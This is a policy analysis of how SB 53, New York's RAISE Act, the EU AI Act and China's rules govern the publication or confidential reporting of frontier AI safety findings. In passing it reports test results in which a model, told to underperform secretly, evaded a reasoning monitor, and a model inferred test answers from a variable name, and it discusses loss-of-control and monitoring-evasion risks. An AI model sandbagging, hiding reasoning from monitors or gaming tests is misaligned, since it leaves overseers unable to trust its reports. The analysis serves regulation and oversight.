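# Conflicting transparency and confidentiality rules for frontier AI findings in the EU, California, New York and China

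## The four sets of rules and the findings they cover

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test those models for dangerous abilities, probe their own safeguards and record what goes wrong. Some of their findings matter to public safety, and four sets of rules now determine who else can see them: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the European Union's AI Act, and China's rules on generative AI services. The two state laws require developers to publish some of these findings. Under the EU's act, most go to a regulator with a duty of confidentiality. China requires companies to submit assessments that the authorities largely do not make public.

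The rules that apply to a developer determine whether it must publish a finding, must report it to a regulator in confidence, or can keep it inside the company. For example, a developer might ask people with no training in biology to plan the steps for producing a dangerous pathogen, giving half of them its new model and the other half only a search engine, and find that the group with the model does markedly better. California's SB 53 would require a company with more than $500 million in revenue to publish at least a summary of such a result when it released the model. In the EU, the same company would normally put the details in a confidential report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A smaller company could release the same model in California without reporting the test to anyone there.

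Whether the biology test counts depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York uses the same definition. Both states exclude information that a person could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so if the group with the search engine had done just as well, the developer would have a good argument that its model added nothing covered by the statutes.

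The AI Act's corresponding term, "systemic risk", refers to large-scale effects of the most capable models on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has no threshold in deaths or dollars, so a finding can matter under the Act even if it falls far short of the Californian definition.

### Kinds of finding

In this report, a "finding" is anything that a developer, an outside evaluator or a regulator learns about a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour, safeguards or incidents. The rules do not treat all of these findings alike.

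A *test result* comes from a deliberate evaluation, like the biology experiment. A *weakness in safeguards* is a way past the protections around a model, such as a phrasing that gets it to answer a question it normally refuses, a gap in a filter, or a hole in the security around the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The same round of testing often produces both. A hostile reader can learn from a test result that a danger exists, and from a well-described weakness how to reach it.

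An *internal-use assessment* concerns a developer's use of its own models inside the company, for example to write code or run experiments. Customers may never have used these models. For internal use, both state laws single out the risk that a model gets around its oversight mechanisms. Large developers send the state a summary of these assessments through a confidential channel, every three months by default.

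An *incident* is something that has already happened. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to report "critical safety incidents", while the AI Act requires them to report "serious incidents", and the two terms cover different events. Whether a behaviour counts as an incident or a test result can depend on where it occurs. In California and New York, a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring is a critical safety incident if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. If the same deception occurs inside such an evaluation, it is a test result, and the duty to report incidents does not apply.

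The last category is the *finding made by a regulator*. The AI Office can demand access to a model and examine it. State officials who review several companies' incident reports may notice a pattern that none of the companies could see. A developer's duty to publish does not cover conclusions that only an official has drawn, so the rules that bind the official determine whether the public hears of them.

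### Who has to comply, and from when

| | Models or services | Who has the fuller duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Same | Same | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with systemic risk presumed above 10^25 operations | Providers of models with systemic risk, whatever their revenue | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
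| China | Public generative AI services able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Providers of those services | 15 August 2023 |

The two state laws sort developers into tiers. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to train one. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

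A developer's duties depend partly on that revenue threshold. Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents and, when it deploys a model, publish a short transparency report with basics such as the release date and intended uses. Only large developers also have to publish summaries of their risk assessments and a framework, which is a written account of how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The civil penalties for failing to publish or report also apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations could therefore keep the biology result to itself. But it could not lie about the result, because both states forbid any frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

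New York adopted this design late. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment that replaced most of it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the first version's definition of large developers, which was based on computing power, with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Under the text of the amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, New York's duties start on 1 January 2027, which is still a few weeks away in early December 2026. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. It has no general start date, so it took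 effect on 1 January 2026 under the state's default rule for ordinary statutes.

The California and New York laws may not stay aligned. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but it cannot change them itself. New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules, and these may add reporting or publication requirements. New York could therefore make more findings public without a new statute.

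The AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model has systemic risk once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the Commission, but can argue that its model does not present such risks. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Revenue is not part of the test. A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations must therefore give the AI Office a full account of its risk testing, but has no duties for that model under the California and New York laws, and no American rule discussed here requires anyone to publish the findings.

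The EU's obligations for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later and include requesting information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or banks use to assess borrowers. The main deadlines moved to December 2027 and August 2028. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cite late technical standards for those systems as one reason for the change. According to the law firm Cooley, the obligations for general-purpose models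 (Articles 51 to 56) and the AI Office's enforcement powers kept their original dates.

One change in the Omnibus does affect findings, because the AI Office now has exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. When a company makes both a model and the chatbot that runs on it, the AI Office will generally supervise both. National authorities keep the lead in some fields, including law enforcement, border control, the courts and finance.

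China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require a provider to carry out a security assessment and complete a filing if it offers the public a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The typical example is a chatbot open to everyone. The requirement does not depend on computing power or revenue. It may well apply to a small firm with a modest public chatbot, but the measures do not cover a company that develops a model and uses it only in-house, however capable the model is. The biology result therefore has no bearing on whether a company must file.

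### The Code of Practice

The AI Act sets out model providers' duties in general terms, and most of the practical detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. A developer that signs the Code can use it to show compliance with the Act, while one that does not sign must show compliance by other adequate means. Developers that refuse to sign have the same obligations under the Act, but they have more room to argue about what they must hand over, because some of the firmest commitments are in the Code. For example, signatories commit to giving the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it.

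The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and it sets out the Model Report, a detailed safety document that signatories give the AI Office. The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant here. Meta declined to sign, and no major Chinese developer appeared on the list.

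### Territorial reach

New York's RAISE Act covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", regardless of where the developer is headquartered. If a developer in Paris or Hangzhou offers New Yorkers a model above the threshold, the model is at least partly deployed in the state.

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. An American company that sells access to its model in Germany must therefore send the AI Office the same reports as a French one. A company can avoid these obligations by keeping its model out of the EU. Similarly, China's measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China.

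SB 53 has no territorial clause. The most plausible reading is that it covers a developer based anywhere that makes its frontier model available to people in California, and probably one that trains its model there. The act defines a frontier developer as "a person" who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and deployment as making the model available to a third party. Because neither definition mentions California, Morrison Foerster concludes that the act may apply outside the state. Read literally, it would cover even a model that a foreign company trained and offers only abroad, which is hard to believe. California courts presume that the legislature did not mean to regulate conduct outside the state unless the statute makes that intention reasonably clear. The state's Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Sullivan v. Oracle* in 2011. A foreign developer could contest even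 the narrower reading, and the state's Attorney General, who alone can sue for the penalties, would first need a court with jurisdiction over the company.

From January 2027, the EU, California and New York rules will all apply to a large American developer that sells at home and in Europe. The Chinese rules will seldom apply to such a developer, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China. The Chinese rules overlap with the others mainly when a Chinese company that has filed in China also offers its model in Europe or the United States.

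### Federal override of the state laws

Since December 2025 the Trump administration has tried to displace state AI laws, so far without a statute. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that would bar states from regulating AI development, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly displace some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts these moves and reports that the Electronic Privacy Information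 Center, a civil liberties group, objects that neither a president nor the commission has power to set state law aside. The most prominent case did not settle the point, because Colorado rewrote its own, broader AI law before any judge ruled on the suits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought. Congress does have that power, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. A House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By July the draft had become the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named SB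 53 and the RAISE Act among the state laws the bill targeted. Trahan's revision of 19 November would instead let more protective state laws stand. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare it with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and find that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws. None has passed. If one did, someone would still have to decide whether a state's duty to publish a finding is "more protective" than a federal duty to report it in confidence.

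## What a developer must publish and what it sends only to a regulator

A large frontier developer that releases a model in both California and Europe has to write up the same safety tests more than once. It publishes a summary on its website, gives the AI Office a Model Report with the full results and methods, and sends California a confidential summary of any catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. New York will also require both summaries from January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI transparency, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

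### Frameworks

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the developer's protections, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks from its own use of its models. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

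The act sets no thresholds for what counts as "dangerous". Each developer can set its own, high or low, and no state official has to approve them. Once a developer has published its framework, however, it faces penalties if it does not follow it.

A framework describes methods, so it need not contain test results. For the biology experiment, it might explain how the company tests novices with and without the model, and how large a difference the company would treat as dangerous. The framework also determines which results the company has to publish later.

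The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this word for word, but one difference could matter. California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires one that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A company could perhaps satisfy California with a sentence saying that it consults biosecurity experts where appropriate, but in New York it would probably have to explain when it consults them and what it does with their conclusions. A developer is unlikely to maintain a separate framework for each state, so New York's wording may set the standard for both.

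Even California has not settled how much detail is enough. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, lists this among the choices the state must make as it implements the act. The approach relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, but they have little to check if a framework is vague.

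### Transparency reports

Test results reach the public through the transparency report. A developer has to publish one before or at the moment it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. On top of the basics that every frontier developer publishes, a large one must add summaries of four things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it conducted under its framework
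- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow the framework for this model

The developer can put all of this in a system card or model card, the document that AI companies usually publish with a new model. New York uses the same wording.

Because the act mentions results separately, a company cannot just say that it tested for biological risk, but it only has to summarise the results. After the biology experiment, it could arguably comply by writing that novices with the model produced markedly better plans than novices without it, that the model had therefore crossed a threshold in the framework, and that the company had added safeguards. It would not have to publish the number of participants, the size of the effect, the tasks or the scoring. It could not present the result as reassuring, because the ban on materially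 misleading statements exempts only those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### Findings outside the duty to publish

SB 53 does not require a developer to publish full results, or findings about models it has not deployed. Giving a model to someone mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A company can therefore train a model, use it internally for months and give it to outside testers without publishing anything about it.

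OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through such a period in 2026. Before the release on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model might reach the highest level of cyber capability on its internal scale, and had tightened security around its own use of it. In a post before the launch, which SB 53 did not require, OpenAI described that capability and the remaining risks, and promised fuller test details in the system card. OpenAI also planned to open the most advanced cyber functions first to a group of testers, which could raise the question of whether the model had been deployed to them under the act. Such access counts as deployment if the testers mainly use the model for their own work, but not if they mainly evaluate it.

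The duty also does not cover assessments conducted outside the developer's framework. These include tests by other people, such as a university team that examines a model on its own initiative, but they can also include the developer's own tests if it keeps more than one safety policy. Anthropic had a detailed voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but shortly before SB 53 took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the act. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher criticises the compliance document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding protections attached to them. The article is not a neutral account, since it relies on tracking by the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies and has filed public complaints about several of them. Whatever Anthropic's motives for keeping two policies,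 it can reasonably argue that SB 53 does not require it to publish even a summary of the results when it tests a model only because the voluntary policy calls for it.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and it explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. If it repeats the biology experiment two months after release and gets a worse result, neither California nor New York requires it to update the report.

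Google's update of Deep Think shows why that decision matters. On 12 February 2026, the company released a new version of this mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework called for evaluations after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied, then added that Google had run further evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week later, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers from the timing and scores that the new Deep Think had been running on the newer model. If so, customers had it for seven days before the public could read about its testing. Even then, whether Google had to publish a transparency report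 on 12 February would depend largely on whether Deep Think counted as a new or substantially modified model.

### The EU's conditional summary

Under Measure 10.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories agree to publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A Model Report summary includes high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The developer removes anything that would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

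The measure does not specify who decides what is necessary. In practice the developer will decide first, and the AI Office may disagree when it reviews compliance. A company that wanted to publish little could argue that the AI Office already has the full results and that publication would add nothing to the assessment of risk. I think it is a fairly good reply that outside researchers can find errors that officials miss, and that companies building products on a model need to know its dangers. But a developer could accept both points and still publish only a page or two.

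The Code also exempts developers from publishing a summary of the Model Report for a model that is at least as safe as a reference model meeting the Code's criteria. California's SB 53 has no equivalent exemption, so a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments for any new model above the computing threshold, however harmless the model turns out to be.

The European summary can cover some risks that fall outside the Californian definition, such as the use of a model to manipulate an election, because the EU counts them as systemic risks. If publication is necessary, the summary includes findings about those risks.

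### The Model Report

Signatories put most of their findings in the Model Report. They have to justify in detail why they consider the model's systemic risks acceptable, including the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. They also describe how they decided to release the model and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision.

The developer must then supply all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation (the technical work of getting a model to show the full range of its abilities). The report compares the model's scores with human scores where those exist. It also compares the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks from the fully elicited model. For the biology experiment, the AI Office would learn how the company ran the test and scored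 the two groups, and how far its safeguards reduced the danger.

For each relevant evaluation, the developer adds at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks. Random selection prevents the developer from choosing five harmless answers. An official can read the model's answer to a novice about handling a pathogen and judge whether the developer scored it too leniently. The developer must also include any transcript that is important for understanding a risk.

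The report describes all the safeguards on the model and their limitations, along with the measures that protect its weights from theft. A good account of those limitations would help an attacker, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to publish one. The developer also outlines its plans for the next six months: the techniques it intends to use to develop the model further, how future versions may differ in capability, and what new safeguards it will add. The report should also cover any change that affects risk more broadly, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow.

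The developer includes any available reports from independent evaluators in the Model Report, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators decide whether to publish their findings. The developer also keeps more detailed records of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release and provides them on request. Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail in the Model Report.

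The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The Code allows redactions in this copy only where national security laws require them. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version contains the justification for release and any changes in the wider risk picture, but the test results can follow later. Customers could therefore be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office receives the biology result. None of these rules requires the company to wait for official approval.

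The European and American approaches differ most on findings made after release. A signatory to the Code has to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for release no longer holds. These grounds can include a serious incident, a near miss, or new evidence that earlier tests underestimated the model. If the company triggers the update by changing the model, it has to finish updating the report before putting the changed version on the market. Otherwise, it has to finish within a reasonable time and send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of finishing. For its most capable models, a signatory also provides an updated report at least every six months, unless, for example, nothing relevant has changed or it will release a more capable model in less than a month.

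### Internal-use summaries

Large developers must send California and New York confidential summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services every three months by default, but a developer can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing. In New York, the state's new office must agree to any change to the schedule.

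Neither law prescribes what the summary must contain, so it can leave out scores, methods and transcripts. The summary also covers only "any" assessment the company has made, so a company that has made none has nothing to summarise. The framework closes part of that gap because it has to cover the risks of internal use. A company that promises a test in its framework and never runs it has broken the framework, but outsiders would find this hard to notice because the summaries that might reveal it are confidential.

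The biology experiment would seldom appear in one of these summaries, because it measures what members of the public could do with the model, and the summaries concern what might happen inside the company. A more typical entry would be a test of whether a model that writes the company's code can hide sabotage from the company's monitoring software. If the company never releases that model, the confidential summary may be the only account of the finding that anyone outside the company receives. The AI Office might not receive an account of it, because signatories must submit a Model Report only when they put a model on the European market.

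The table shows how much of the biology result each document has to contain.

| | Transparency report (California, New York) | Public summary (EU Code) | Model Report (EU Code) | Internal-use summary (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Everyone | Everyone | AI Office | State officials |
| Timing | By deployment | No fixed date; only if necessary for assessing or mitigating risk | By market release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Every three months by default |
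| Result | Summary | High-level description | All relevant results, compared with humans where possible | Summary, if the test concerns risk from internal use |
| Method | Not required | Not required | Tasks, scoring and elicitation | Not required |
| The model's answers | Not required | Not required | At least five random samples, more on request | Not required |
| Safeguards | Summary of steps under the framework | High-level description | Full description, with limitations | Not specified |
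| A worse result after release | Only with a new or substantially modified model | In an updated summary, if necessary | In an update, if it undermines the case for release | Not unless it concerns internal use |

### What OpenAI published in 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the framework that SB 53 requires in California, and in the EU it is the public summary of a fuller framework. OpenAI says in the document that it records the results of its risk assessments in a Model Report, and that "Transparency Reports" is the Californian name for the same thing. That cannot be quite right unless OpenAI intends to publish its Model Reports, because a document sent only to the AI Office does not satisfy SB 53. But OpenAI also says that it publishes details of its assessments in system cards, which can meet the Californian duty.

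OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains much more detail than a summary. OpenAI used four sets of laboratory questions to test whether the model could help novices create known biological threats, and it published the score and warning threshold for each set. It also published scores that count refusals as successes, so that safety training would not hide the model's knowledge.

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes | Threshold |
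|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

With refusals counted as successes, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as having "High" biological capability. The company also explained who wrote the questions and how it set the thresholds. It disclosed a flaw in an older test it was retiring, which was that some versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a variable's name. SB 53 does not clearly require any of this detail, and OpenAI could probably have complied by publishing a few paragraphs.

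Some of the results were unflattering. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate failures, but nearly all of those by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was much better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. The card includes the institute's caveat that it had limited time and could not complete some of its tests.

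The card also includes a finding that the public probably should not see in full. SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, tested whether Astra could help someone get around the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. A version of the model without the usual refusals produced the first answer that SecureBio had ever given full marks on both of its criteria, although its experts doubted that the plan was practical. OpenAI published the score and a description of the result, but not the answer. Under the Code, that answer may well count as a transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk. If it does, and OpenAI has it, the AI Office would have a good claim to see it.

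This one company's card shows that a developer can publish much more than California requires and still keep the most dangerous material private. It is not enough to show what the industry as a whole discloses.

### Complaints about compliance

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the act taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, its existing internal policy on severe risks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

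OpenAI denied any violation and called the wording of its policy ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, based on indirect tests and its internal experts' judgement, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

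This complaint was about whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. The Midas Project could make it only because OpenAI had published both the framework and a safety report on the model that explained its narrower reading of the framework. If that reading changed the framework rather than clarified it, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish the amended text with a justification within 30 days. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

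The second complaint does concern publication. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI committed to assessing models for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, and it defined three risk tiers for most of these categories. In September, the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, for GPT-5.6 in July or for GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). It also accused the company of failing to publish a required assessment of loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It said the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and the newer document explains how its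 practices fit particular legal requirements.

For two of the categories, I doubt that the missing tiers deprived the public of much, because readers can work them out from OpenAI's ratings with some effort. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, and its definition of that level is almost identical to Tier 3 in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The "High" biological rating similarly corresponds to Tier 2. Harmful manipulation has no defined tiers, because OpenAI considers its approach to that risk exploratory.

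OpenAI's disclosure on loss of control is harder to defend. SB 53 names loss of control as a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI states in its framework that it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. OpenAI owed the public a summary of that assessment if it made one for Astra, and may have failed to follow its own framework if it did not. Its best answer is probably that the system card's long passages on alignment and monitoring are the summary, whatever their title. Those passages contain a lot of relevant evidence, but they don't give the company's conclusion about which loss-of-control tier Astra had reached, even though Tier 2 refers to a model's ability to evade monitoring of its reasoning, which OpenAI had tested at length. However, the framework promises tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. A court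 might accept that as a reason for not publishing a tier number, but it seems a weaker reason for not publishing any conclusion.

OpenAI now identifies its May 2026 framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. That would make it harder for outsiders to bring a complaint like the one in February, that the company had departed from the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project could answer that OpenAI describes the two documents as together setting out its practices, but the act refers to a developer's "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has identified the May document as that framework.

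No court appears to have ruled on any of these accusations, and none of them is an established breach. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which Gallagher considers far too little to deter a company valued at $730 billion. On 29 September 2026, the Attorney General's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena is part of an investigation into incidents involving OpenAI's models, in particular one that affected Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The department did not mention the missing risk tiers, but it said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with Californian law more broadly.

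## What a developer may withhold from its reports

California and New York let a developer redact parts of the documents it has to publish. The EU's Code of Practice lets signatories omit sensitive material from their public summaries but lets them withhold very little from the AI Office. The permitted reasons for withholding information also differ, which matters most to a company that has to obey another country's secrecy laws.

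### The grounds in California and New York

Under both state laws, a developer can redact a framework or transparency report only where necessary to protect public safety, US national security, or its own cybersecurity or trade secrets, or "to comply with any federal or state law". The New York State Senate copied the clause from California almost word for word. No official has to approve a redaction in advance.

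The list does not include embarrassment or ordinary commercial sensitivity. A company that wants to hide a bad score from its customers would have to argue that the score is a trade secret. Neither act defines that term. California's general trade-secret statute covers information that has economic value because others do not know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. New York has no such statute, and its courts have traditionally excluded information about single events in a business from trade-secret protection. A testing method that a company uses on every model could qualify in both states, but one model's score on one test would be hard to defend as a trade secret in New York.

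The cybersecurity ground covers only the developer's own security. If a test shows that a model can break into a widely used hospital system, the developer has to cite public safety to keep the method out of its report. The exception for federal and state law would cover, for example, nuclear weapons data that federal law restricts or personal details that a state privacy law protects.

Foreign law is not among the listed grounds for redaction. A French company could not redact a result just because French defence-secrecy rules forbid publication, and a Chinese company could not rely on China's state secrets law. Each would need another ground. One would often be available for hazardous detail, since the public safety ground has no geographical limit, and for a valuable technique, which may be a trade secret. It would be much harder to find one for a plain statement that a model had crossed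 a danger threshold. An American company could not justify redacting a finding on the basis that it had given the same finding to the AI Office in confidence, because the EU's confidentiality rules are neither federal nor state law.

A developer will often have no need to redact anything, because both acts require only summaries of test results. It can write a short summary that omits the dangerous detail and have no redaction to explain. A company that publishes its full test report with three lines blacked out has to explain those three lines. The duty to explain redactions therefore places a heavier burden on developers that publish a lot than on those that publish the minimum.

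### Checks on redaction

A developer that redacts a document must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. A note such as "one laboratory procedure, removed for public safety" would probably be enough. The developer can say less if even that would help an attacker, because the duty to describe the redaction applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction".

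Neither act requires the developer to show the full text to anyone. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 required developers to give state officials unredacted safety protocols on request, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). The 2026 amendment dropped this requirement. An attorney general who suspects abuse can still try to subpoena the full text, which should still exist because of the five-year rule. A large developer that redacts more than necessary may have failed to publish a compliant document and could face a civil penalty.

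The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is a second check. It also covers statements about how a developer manages that risk and, for a large developer, whether it follows its framework. The ban applies to more than the documents the acts require, so it can cover a blog post or a voluntary report.

A redaction can make a true sentence misleading. Suppose nobody in the biology experiment produced a fully workable plan, but several people with the model came close. If the company published the first fact and blacked out the second, readers would reasonably conclude that the model had been little help. The ban does not apply, however, to a company that has no duty to publish a finding and says nothing about the subject, because it has made no statement.

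The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith can protect a developer whose statement turns out to be wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk that its models would help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". By August the company had found that its filters against biological misuse had not been running on its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had used the models there without the filters between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic then revised its February rating to "low". If it did not know in February that the filters were off, its defence under SB 53 would depend on whether it was reasonable not to have checked. It could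 also argue that its report uses "catastrophic risk" in its own sense, not the statutory one.

### What signatories of the Code can withhold

Signatories can leave "sensitive commercial information" out of their public summaries. This category is broader than trade secrets and could plausibly include a product plan or the terms of a contract. They can also remove anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. The European Commission's text does not require signatories to mark what they removed or give a reason, so readers may not know that anything is missing.

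Developers send the Model Report to the AI Office without redactions, unless "national security laws to which Signatories are subject" require them. They can't redact trade secrets, because the officials who receive the report have a duty of confidentiality. A national security law must require the redaction, not merely permit it, but it can be the law of a country outside the EU. An American company could redact nuclear data that US law classifies. A Chinese company that signed the Code could redact material covered by China's secrecy law, although that law would not by itself justify a redaction in California. Developers can avoid some of these conflicts by testing with unclassified substitutes for classified material, a method the Code gives as an example.

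The exception for national security appears only in the rule on Model Reports. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted framework, with no stated exception. They can redact incident reports only to comply with other Union law, such as the rules on victims' personal data. Read literally, these rules would let an American company leave a classified detail out of its Model Report but not out of a later report on an incident involving the same model. The difference may be a drafting oversight, and such a company would probably ask the AI Office for an exception.

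Existing confidentiality obligations can also keep an outside evaluator's report out of the Model Report. A developer that feared a critical report could put a strict confidentiality clause in the evaluator's contract before testing began. The clause could keep out only the evaluator's own interpretation, because the developer would still have to give the AI Office the relevant results and methods.

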